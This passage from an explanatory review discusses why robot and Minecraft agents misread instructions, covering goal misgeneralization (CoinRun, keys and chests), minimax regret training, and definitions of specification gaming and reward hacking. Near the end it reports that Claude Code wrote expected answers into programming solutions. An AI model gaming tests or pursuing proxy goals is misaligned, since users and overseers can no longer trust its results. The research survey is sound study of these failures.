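| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
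| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |

With instructions, all three averaged between 94% and 97%. OpenVLA-OFT did almost exactly as well on the Object suite without being told what to pick up.

The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene. A robot that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, about as often as OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 did. So the robots need the instruction much more when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

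Fang and colleagues also removed the training object from the CF-Spatial scenes and left the instructions unchanged. Average grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and average success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Many of the earlier failures were therefore on tasks the robots could do without the training object present. But OpenVLA-OFT still touched the right object in only 31.9% of trials, so the training object wasn't its only problem.

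### The same motion for a missing object

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, suggested that some robots barely look for the object. The researchers moved or removed the target, replaced it with an unrelated object, or changed the instruction to nonsense such as "xxx". In their examples, the arm made nearly the same motion every time. When the target was gone, the arm still reached for where it had been. When they put alphabet soup where the salad dressing had stood, the robot picked up the soup.

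These are illustrations, so they can't show how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues did measure success after other changes. Averaging their results for the ten tasks in the Object suite gives:

| Model | Original test | Reworded instruction | Objects moved | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 99% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 98% | 97% | 2% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 98% | 96% | 17% | 1% |

A robot that ignored the instruction would get the same score as in the second column, because the right action hadn't changed. The score therefore doesn't show good language understanding.

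Later measurements support the original results for moved objects, but not the near-zero scores for different tasks. For moved objects, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, measured 0.2% for π0 and 16.6% for π0.5 on the same suite. For different tasks, they measured 24.7% for π0 and 29.6% for π0.5 across three of the suites. The original test may have been faulty, because Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, corrected how it delivers instructions before using it.

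The claim that nonsense instructions make no difference was also too strong. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, success on the Object suite fell from at least 98% to between 49% and 87%, depending on the model. On the Goal suite, it fell to between 4% and 12%. Words do affect these robots, but often not by directing them to the object they name.

### How a scene can replace an instruction

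Fang and colleagues propose an explanation that begins with how people collect demonstrations. Many tasks are possible in a kitchen scene, but someone recording demonstrations usually chooses one or a few and repeats them. Training then adjusts the model until its movements match the recorded ones. If every image of a scene comes with the same movement, the model can predict the movement from the image alone. Learning what the instruction means wouldn't reduce its error further, so training does little to teach it. When someone later gives a new instruction in that scene, the image still predicts the old movement.

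*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process with a chest of drawers. If opening a drawer is the most likely task whenever a chest of drawers is in view, the words "open the drawer" add almost no information.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a scene leaves open. Their "scene entropy" is the average uncertainty about the task once the scene is known:

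$$H = \sum_s w_s h_s, \qquad h_s = \sum_t q_{st} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{st}}$$

Here $w_s$ is the share of training demonstrations that come from scene $s$, $h_s$ is the uncertainty about the task within that scene, and $q_{st}$ is the share of its demonstrations that show task $t$. The result is 0 bits if the scene always determines the task. LIBERO scores 0.88 bits, nearly all of it from the Goal suite, because the scene almost completely determines the task in the other three suites. Ten equally common tasks in one scene give $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, and Goal is one of four suites, so it contributes about a quarter of that, or 0.83 bits.

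RoboFollow's own training scenes average 3.78 bits, with up to 16 tasks in the same scene. If the explanation is right, robots trained on them should depend heavily on the instruction, as π0.5 did. Its average score for choosing what the instruction asked for was about 92% in familiar conditions and 15% with an empty instruction.

But the score fell to about 56% when Guo and colleagues swapped the positions of objects, and to 39% when they combined familiar words in new ways. More varied tasks had made the instruction necessary, but π0.5 still hadn't learned to apply it reliably in new situations.

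### When a noun becomes a label for a place

One reason is that a robot can respond to a noun without using it to find the object. In LIBERO's demonstrations of picking up the salad dressing, the bottle is always in about the same place. Looking for the bottle and going to its usual place produce the same movement, so the demonstrations can't teach the robot which to do.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two by asking for another object in a familiar scene and recording where the gripper first closed. It could go to the place it had learned for that scene, to the place where the newly requested object had stood during training, or to where that object was now:

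| Model | Scene's usual place | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 3% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

The first three models mostly followed the scene rather than the instruction. The π models responded to the instruction, but as if the object's name referred to a place, and they went there even though a different object was now in it.

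This seems to conflict with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that π0.5 usually goes for the scene's original target. LIBERO's layout may explain part of the difference. In the Object suite, the object to pick up always stands in one of two positions, so the original target often stands where the newly requested object used to be. A robot that went to that position would appear to be following the scene.

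The π models don't just replay fixed motions, either. Chen and colleagues swapped two objects, then moved the one now in the target's old place. In all nine trials, π0.5 adjusted its reach to follow that object, even though it was the wrong one. Across 381 trials with various changes, 69% of π0.5's attempts followed a familiar behaviour and only 4% ended in incoherent movement.

### Strengthening the instruction

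Fang and colleagues' repair, counterfactual action guidance, leaves the trained robot model as it is. At each decision, one calculation predicts the movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and another predicts it without the instruction, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The method then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

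At $\omega = 1$ the robot behaves as usual. Suppose it would move 10 cm left without the instruction and 8 cm left with it. The instruction shifts the movement 2 cm to the right. At $\omega = 1.5$ that shift grows to 3 cm, so the robot moves 7 cm left. If the instruction made no difference to the movement, raising $\omega$ would have no effect.

The prediction without an instruction can come from the same model or from a second one trained only on images and movements. Using the second model works better but nearly doubles the memory needed, from 8.5 to 16.5 GB. Either way, each decision takes about 130 milliseconds instead of 80.

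| Grounding rate on LIBERO-CF | No guidance | Same model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 31.9% | 37.3% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 40.5% | 46.3% |

Even with the better version, π0.5 touched the old training object in 52.2% of trials, more often than the instructed one. It completed the instructed task in 21.7%, up from 13.2%.

On a real robot, the second-model version raised grounding by 9.4 percentage points and success by 17.2 points. The hardest scene had three identical white cups in a row. Fang and colleagues had given the robot 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and one with each of the others. When they asked for the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in 8 of 10 trials without guidance and 7 of 10 with guidance.

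Guidance can also backfire if the robot has learned to associate "alphabet soup" with a particular place, because exaggerating the effect of the words pushes the robot harder toward that place. Zhang and colleagues tested the same-model version on π0.5 with the soup moved and butter in its old position. The robot reached the soup in 21 of 50 trials without guidance but in only 5 with guidance, when it usually took the butter instead. Success on the original LIBERO tasks also fell, from 96.7% to 87.7%.

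They found that the instruction affects π0.5's movements by two routes. In one, the model connects the object's name with the part of the image that shows it. The other goes directly from the words to the movement. In 200 trials with moved objects, π0.5 reached the right object 29 times. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route increased it to 64.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first route and suppressed the second. On the Object suite with moved objects, the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the target rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The change depends on the model being able to find the object, so it didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name the model hardly connected with the right part of the image.

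### Showing what else the robot could have done

The other approach is to change the training data so that the same scene comes with different instructions and movements. Glossop and colleagues do this without new recordings. At chosen moments in an existing recording, a vision-language model generates an instruction for something else the robot could have done, such as turning toward a door instead of a hallway, along with a simple command, such as "turn left". A second policy, trained on simple commands, produces the matching movement, and the researchers add the new instruction and movement to the training data. Because the same image now appears with at least two instructions that require different movements, the robot has to use the words to predict the right one.

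They ran 645 navigation trials with a wheeled robot, covering several systems, and 120 trials with a robot arm picking out objects among distractors. Adding up the individual results gives:

| Test | Ordinary training data | With CAST data |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 23 of 135 | 68 of 135 |
| Arm, with distractors | 19 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Arm, without distractors | 32 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

(The paper prints 35 instead of 32 for the arm with distractors, but its six task scores add up to 32.)

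The last row comes from another 120 trials. Performance was about the same with and without CAST when the scene offered only one plausible task, which suggests that CAST mainly improved instruction following rather than grasping. But the results varied a lot between tasks. With distractors present, CAST raised the score for putting a mushroom in a pot from 0 to 8 out of 10, but lowered it for putting the mushroom on a plate from 8 to 4.

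The labels are also noisy. Human judges accepted only about 70% of the invented navigation instructions and movements, and some of the movements would have caused a collision. CAST doesn't create new images, so it can't show the robot a familiar object in an unfamiliar place.

Chen and colleagues fill in that missing case by pairing demonstrations that share an instruction but differ in layout. This raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, with the same number of demonstrations, successes with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40.

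The robot must be able to see which layout it is in. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Even a few real demonstrations of the neglected tasks can help. On four such tasks, Fang and colleagues' robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one demonstration per task and 22 with two. Adding guidance raised these to 8, 20 and 30. The exact numbers are uncertain with so few trials, but the improvement fits the idea that the robot had too rarely needed the instruction to choose its action in the original data.

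### What this implies for the bucket of milk

In Jiang and Lu's harvest training, as in most of LIBERO, the scene was enough to identify the task. If we count the tool as part of the scene, the scene entropy was 0 bits, compared with $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits, in hunting. That fits COPL's higher precision in hunting, although the text policies had about the same precision in both.

An agent that is told to harvest water and returns with milk may therefore be making the same kind of error as a robot that picks up the soup. The robots make this error without any gap, so a gap is a poor default explanation for the milk. The causes may still differ, because the robots copied demonstrations while the Minecraft agents learned from rewards, including one for approaching the target.

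Researchers could easily repeat Fang and colleagues' removal test in Minecraft by taking the cow and the mooshroom out of the water scene and checking whether the agents fill their buckets at the river more often. If they do, the animals were distracting the agents from a task they could already do. To show that the gap also causes errors, researchers would have to find that agents take the wrong item more often on tasks with a gap than on tasks without one, when the training scenes for both are equally predictable.

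## If the reward is right, what does the agent learn to want?

An agent that earns 100 points for milking a cow isn't told which part of the episode earned them. Just before the points arrived, it had reached a cow, used a bucket on it and ended up holding milk. If these always happen together in training, an agent that has learned to use buckets on cows earns as much as one that has learned to get milk, so training can't favour either.

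The difference appears only in a scene where the two goals lead to different actions. Suppose someone tells the agent to "get milk" when there is a full bucket of milk on the ground nearby and a cow on the far side of the field. An agent that has learned to get milk picks up the bucket, while one that has learned to go to cows walks past it.

This assumes that only the milk earns reward. With COPL's focal reward, an agent that lingered around cows might simply be maximising its reward. The problem in this section can arise even if the reward is exactly what the designer intended.

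### A wrong goal or a lost skill

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The paper defines this as when an agent in an environment that differs from its training still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. It calls the reward the agent trained on the intended objective, $R$, and the one the agent now appears to maximise the behavioural objective, $R'$.

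An agent that walks past the milk it was supposed to get and straight to a distant cow still has its skills, unlike one that has lost a skill and walks into fences or swings its bucket at empty air. Langosco and colleagues argue that the capable agent's failure may be more dangerous, because it can do far more damage than a clumsy agent can.

Making the agent more skilled may not help either. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans using a model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. A better model of the world makes the agent less clumsy, but if the reward estimate is biased, the agent also becomes better at reaching the wrong goal.

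"Goal" and "want" are shorthand here. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Langosco paper, counts an agent as having a goal if describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour. It doesn't assume that the agent's network stores the goal anywhere.

The 2022 paper also has a formal test. It compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$: that the agent was pursuing some reward $R$, or that it was following some fixed rule $d$ with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand ($\eta$):

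$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

If the reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. Langosco and colleagues tried this test on paths they generated by rule in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in their other experiments they inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

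Jiang and Lu's text policies roughly fit the definition. When told to harvest water, they competently milked a cow in more than half of episodes. The fit is only rough because both the instruction and the scene were new, and failing to understand a new word could count as a missing skill.

### Keys and chests

One of Langosco and colleagues' experiments has nearly the same structure as the cow and the milk. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Walking over a key adds it to the agent's inventory, which appears in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent reaches a chest while it has a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, but not for picking up keys.

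The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with 3 keys and 6 chests, for example, the agent could open only 3 chests, and it needed every key to do so. The best strategy therefore included collecting all the keys, and an agent that valued keys for their own sake would do well as long as it also visited chests.

For the test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, so there were twice as many keys as chests. With 6 keys and 3 chests, half the keys are useless. The rule for earning reward stayed the same, and an agent that valued only opened chests would ignore the extra keys.

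Instead, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this goal because collecting keys gave it more frequent signs of progress than opening chests did.

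The paper doesn't report how often the agent collected useless keys. The average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but the test mazes also had a different mix of objects, so even an ideal agent might have earned a different amount. The detours lost the agent little reward, since at the paper's discount factor of 0.999, spending 50 extra steps on a key reduces the value of the next chest by only about 5%. Chasing the inventory display lost it much more, because it then gave up the remaining chests altogether.

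In the milk task, the cow is the means and the milk earns the reward. The comparison with keys and chests is imperfect, since a key opens only one chest, while one cow can fill any number of buckets. The keys and chests are also visible from the start, but the bucket of milk doesn't exist until the agent has milked the cow. A comparable Minecraft test could let the episode continue after the agent has filled its only bucket, with more cows in the field and another source of reward nearby. If the agent kept going to the cows, that would suggest it had learned to value reaching them.

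### Other habits that outlive their use

The same thing can happen outside games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system, even one that doesn't learn by reinforcement, can competently pursue an undesired goal when its designers have specified the task correctly. A summary of that work, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), describes how researchers gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher asked the right questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it still asked something, such as "What's 6?", when there were none. Asking had been a means of finding the answer, but the model did it even when it already had all the numbers.

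In another example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert in the same space visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with one that used the wrong order. The agent followed that one too, although it could observe that it was losing reward.

The researchers found the sphere example by accident, but had to work to produce some of the others. The post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* describes a grid world with monsters, where shields mattered much more than apples during training. The researchers wanted the agent to keep collecting shields in longer episodes, when it should have moved on to apples. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead, so they made the monsters faster. They also tried many ideas that never worked well enough to publish. The published examples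 therefore show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it happens when nobody is trying to produce it.

CoinRun is the best-known example. In this platform game the agent has to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent ignore it much less often.

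An agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and seeing the coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where its estimated reward was highest.

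### The line and the gem

In these examples the agent confuses a goal with something that leads to it, or with the place where the goal usually is. An agent can also be wrong about which feature of the goal matters. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes trials where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The obvious conclusion is that the agent had learned "yellow" instead of "line".

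Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked at this more closely in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The two objects were also slightly different shades of yellow. The researchers therefore built a simpler version with small mazes, clearly visible objects and pure colours. This cut the training time from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and run more than 10 million test episodes.

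They began by training 100 agents to find a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and, in this case, the mazes it trains on. Most of these agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when choosing between a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Someone who had trained only one agent could have concluded that agents learn colour or that they learn shape, depending on the seed.

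Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation depends on how computers store images. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red channel or the green one. On a black background, each channel shows different objects:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
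|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (in training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for colour. Faced with a green line and a yellow gem, the same agent sees both and, following the same rule, may choose the line, which looks like a preference for shape.

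To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and tested them with a red line against a green one. The agents split roughly evenly. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$), which leaves a lot unexplained. One agent, for example, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

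They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the seed. Just one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the mazes well. A researcher who trained five or ten agents would probably never see behaviour this rare.

The finding that an agent learned colour, not shape, may therefore apply only to one training run or one pair of test objects, not to the training method. Jiang and Lu's Minecraft models also varied widely on some tasks, so if one agent walks past the milk to reach a cow, another trained with a different seed might not.

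### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite preference in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects and recorded which one they reached first. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Brown and Young used a different network and different images from Langosco and colleagues, so the results don't contradict each other. They trained only one agent per training sequence, so averages over many agents are more reliable than these two cases.

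They mainly studied what happens when training has two stages with different goals. Agents kept much of what they had learned to value in the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred diamonds and blue things.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal as a whole reaches a fixed level. If that level is 10 and every feature is equally easy to learn, the model gives:

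| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 5 because it is red. Training therefore adds only 5 more points, split between red and cross, and the agent ends up valuing crosses half as much as it would have without the first stage. It still values diamonds, because nothing in the second stage lowers their value.

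The full model lets some features have more influence than others. When the agents clearly preferred one of two objects, it correctly predicted which one 87.7% of the time. A version that used only the last stage of training was right 77.3% of the time, so the first stage clearly mattered. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that ignored the order was right 87.1% of the time.

If the same pattern holds in Minecraft, removing a shaping reward late in training might not remove its influence. An agent that first learned to value being near cows could keep valuing it, and it might learn less about the milk because the cow already predicted the reward. Nobody appears to have tested this.

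### Training where the two goals disagree

One remedy suggested by CoinRun is to include some levels where the intended goal and the substitute lead to different behaviour, but a designer may not know what the substitute is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that looks for such levels automatically.

They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the substitute goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that 1% of the levels are distinguishing. An agent that fails only those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can stop with this agent, even though the agent would fail almost every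 level if almost all of them were distinguishing. Their first theorem generalises this argument to show that ordinary training can produce such an agent, though it doesn't show that it will.

The alternative uses regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. For a policy $\pi$ on a mix of levels $\Lambda$, with $V$ for the expected reward, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\Lambda) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - V(\pi;\Lambda)$$

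Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\, G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

A second program, the adversary, chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent always runs to the corner of a maze, the adversary gives it mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, until running to the corner no longer earns reward.

The second theorem guarantees that this works under ideal conditions. A policy that acts optimally on every level has zero regret, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mix of levels, including the mix it encounters after training.

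The guarantee depends on someone being able to generate the distinguishing levels, on the reward being correct in them, and on the agent seeing the whole level. An agent in Minecraft sees only what is in front of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee can be much weaker when the agent sees only part of the level.

The experiments tested the idea in three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one and on a dish in another. The third had keys and chests. Its ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while levels meant to be distinguishing had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in the underlying supply of levels varied from zero to 10%, with 100% for comparison.

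With ordinary training, agents pursued the substitute goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and keys-and-chests mazes, or about 1% in the dish mazes. In the corner mazes, every version of the regret method worked at 1%. The best version could edit levels as well as select them, and it had access to each level's true best score. It worked well in all three kinds of maze even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

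But that version relied on information designers don't normally have. A more realistic version estimates the best possible score on a level as the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. This worked badly with keys and chests. If a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, the estimate is 1. An agent that keeps opening one chest then appears to have no regret, so the adversary drops the level the agent would have learned most from. With this estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

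The method also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. When there were none, the method could succeed only if its edits could create them. For example, the edits had to be able to move the cheese out of the corner, because moving walls would leave it there.

### Separating the cow from the milk

To apply this to "get milk", a designer would need scenes in which cows and milk come apart. Suppose that milk earns 100 points, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent has learned only to go to cows and use its bucket on them:

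| Scene | Best possible | This agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow 10 steps away, no other milk | 90.4 | 90.4 | 0 |
| Cow 60 steps away, full milk bucket on the ground 10 steps away | 90.4 | 54.7 | 35.7 |
| Cow behind a fence, full milk bucket on the ground 10 steps away | 90.4 | 0 | 90.4 |

The first scene is like the original task, and the agent could repeat it forever without learning anything new about its goal. An adversary looking for regret would choose the third scene, but only if the program that generates scenes can put milk on the ground and cows behind fences. Someone still has to think of these possibilities or build a generator flexible enough to produce them.

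The agent also needs practice at picking things up. If it has never collected an item from the ground, it might walk past the bucket because it lacks the skill to recognise the milk or take it, and the test would then be weak evidence about its goal.

For "milk a cow", the same scenes could make things worse. Picking up someone else's milk doesn't carry out that instruction, but a check that only counts milk buckets would reward it. The more of these scenes the agent trained on, the more it would learn to avoid milking. A designer would have to fix the check before adding the scenes, because the method depends on the reward being right in unusual scenes too.

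A safer variation for "milk a cow" is to give the agent equal numbers of milk and water tasks in the same place, so that using the bucket on the cow earns no reward half the time. This should break the habit of taking any bucket to a cow, but it wouldn't show whether the agent valued the cow or the milk on the milk tasks.

### Who decides that the goal is wrong?

One could fairly object that these agents did nothing wrong. If every reward in training came from a yellow line, "find yellow things" fits the data as well as "find lines". Koch and colleagues acknowledge that expecting an agent to prefer the coin to the end of the level "may seem unreasonable" when the two always went together. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call choosing the gem a misgeneralization only if the designer intended the goal to be a line. On this view, the agent's goal is wrong only relative to an intention that the designer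 never put into the training data.

The objection is correct about the data for the line and the gem. Koch and colleagues reply that this is why the problem is hard. Complex environments contain many features that correlate with the reward in training but may not later, and designers can't list them all in advance. Someone who deploys an agent to fetch milk needs it to do that even if its training didn't rule out the alternatives.

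The objection also doesn't cover every case. When 1% of the corner mazes had the cheese somewhere else, the reward in those mazes didn't match "go to the corner", but agents with ordinary training still learned to go there. In keys and chests, picking up a key never earned a reward, but that evidence is less clear because the training mazes never had more keys than the agent could use, so it had no reason to leave any behind.

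If cows and milk always went together in training, the designer needs to add scenes that separate them. If training already included such scenes and the agent still heads for the cow, they were probably too rare to affect its average reward, and the designer needs to use them more often.

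## Is taking the wrong item specification gaming?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call the same thing reward hacking. It requires a reward or a check that leaves something out, and the agents that collected useless keys had trained on a correct reward. The wrong items that Jiang and Lu counted weren't gaming either, because none passed the success check. Other things an agent might do around cows and sheep would fit the definition.

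### The brick that the arm turned over

Krakovna and colleagues' main example is a robot arm that had to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside. The agent turned the red brick over so that its underside faced upward, instead of picking it up and stacking it. They point out that a fuller specification would also require the red brick's top to be above its bottom and its bottom to line up with the top of the blue brick.

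The example comes from an experiment with a simulated arm in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov and colleagues, 2017). The paper's one-clause account differs in that the agent turned the brick over because the reward for grasping it, one stage of the task, used the wrong reference point on the brick. So the agent exploited a shaping reward, not the test for a finished stack. Popov and colleagues noticed this while designing the rewards and don't report how often it happened.

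Taking the wrong item is still specification gaming as Krakovna and colleagues use the term, because they count shaping rewards and the training environment as parts of the specification. The height of the brick was meant as evidence that the arm had lifted it, much as a bucket of milk is meant as evidence that the agent has milked a cow.

### When the check prefers the worse policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical definition of when this can go wrong. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the reward the agent trains on, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the reward the designer really has in mind. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

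$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement in training but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Suppose an agent has to "shear a sheep", but the shears are lying on the far side of a field. Fetching them and shearing a sheep takes 120 steps. Punching the nearest sheep until it dies and picking up the wool takes 30. The check pays 100 for wool from any source, while the user values the result at 100 only if the agent sheared the sheep. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

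| Policy | Return from the wool count | Return by what the user meant |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the shears and shear a sheep | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Kill a sheep for its wool | 74.0 | 0 |

Killing earns more than shearing under the wool count but less under the user's reward, so the rewards are hackable. If the agent starts with the shears in its hand and can shear a sheep in 20 steps, shearing is worth 81.8 under both rewards, more than killing is worth under either. The rewards are then unhackable relative to these two policies, even though the check hasn't changed.

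So a reward can leave something out and still be safe. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the robot earns 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it can never earn more points by choosing rooms that are worth less to the owner. If it earns a point only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms.

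The rewards in these examples are unhackable only because the examples include so few policies. Training also produces half-learned policies. An agent holding shears that succeeds in half its episodes and gets nothing in the rest has a return of 40.9 under both rewards. The wool count would rank it below an agent that reliably kills sheep, so the rewards become hackable once this agent is included.

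Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. If the set includes every policy that chooses actions with any mix of probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A wool count and the preferences of a user who cares about shearing meet neither condition.

This is a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and failing it doesn't mean that an agent will find the loophole. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this standard the canonical definition of reward hacking, but the definition describes a pair of rewards, not something an agent has done.

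### Two questions for four cases

An agent's behaviour is specification gaming if it earned the reward but did not do what the instruction meant.

| Behaviour | Did it earn the reward? | Did it do what the instruction meant? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking milk when told to "harvest water" | no | no | error |
| Killing a sheep for wool when told to "shear a sheep" | yes, if the check only counts wool | no | specification gaming |
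| Lingering beside a cow when told to "milk a cow" | yes, the shaping reward | no | gaming of the training reward |
| Collecting more keys than there are chests to open | no | no | goal misgeneralization |

Collecting milk instead of water was not gaming, because milk earned nothing in the water test. It would have been gaming if the check had accepted any full bucket.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in programming, applies the same reasoning to programs that fail the tests the model can see. Such a program has neither solved the task nor exploited the tests. This excludes failed attempts to cheat, which *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) does count. On programming problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code submitted three solutions with some of the expected answers written into them, and the *EvilGenie* table shows that two of these failed even the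 visible tests. Calling an unsuccessful attempt gaming requires evidence of what the agent was trying to do, and there is no sign that the Minecraft agents were trying to pass off milk as water.

Nobody has reported an agent that killed a sheep when told to shear it, so this case is hypothetical. If the instruction were "harvest wool", killing the sheep wouldn't be gaming.

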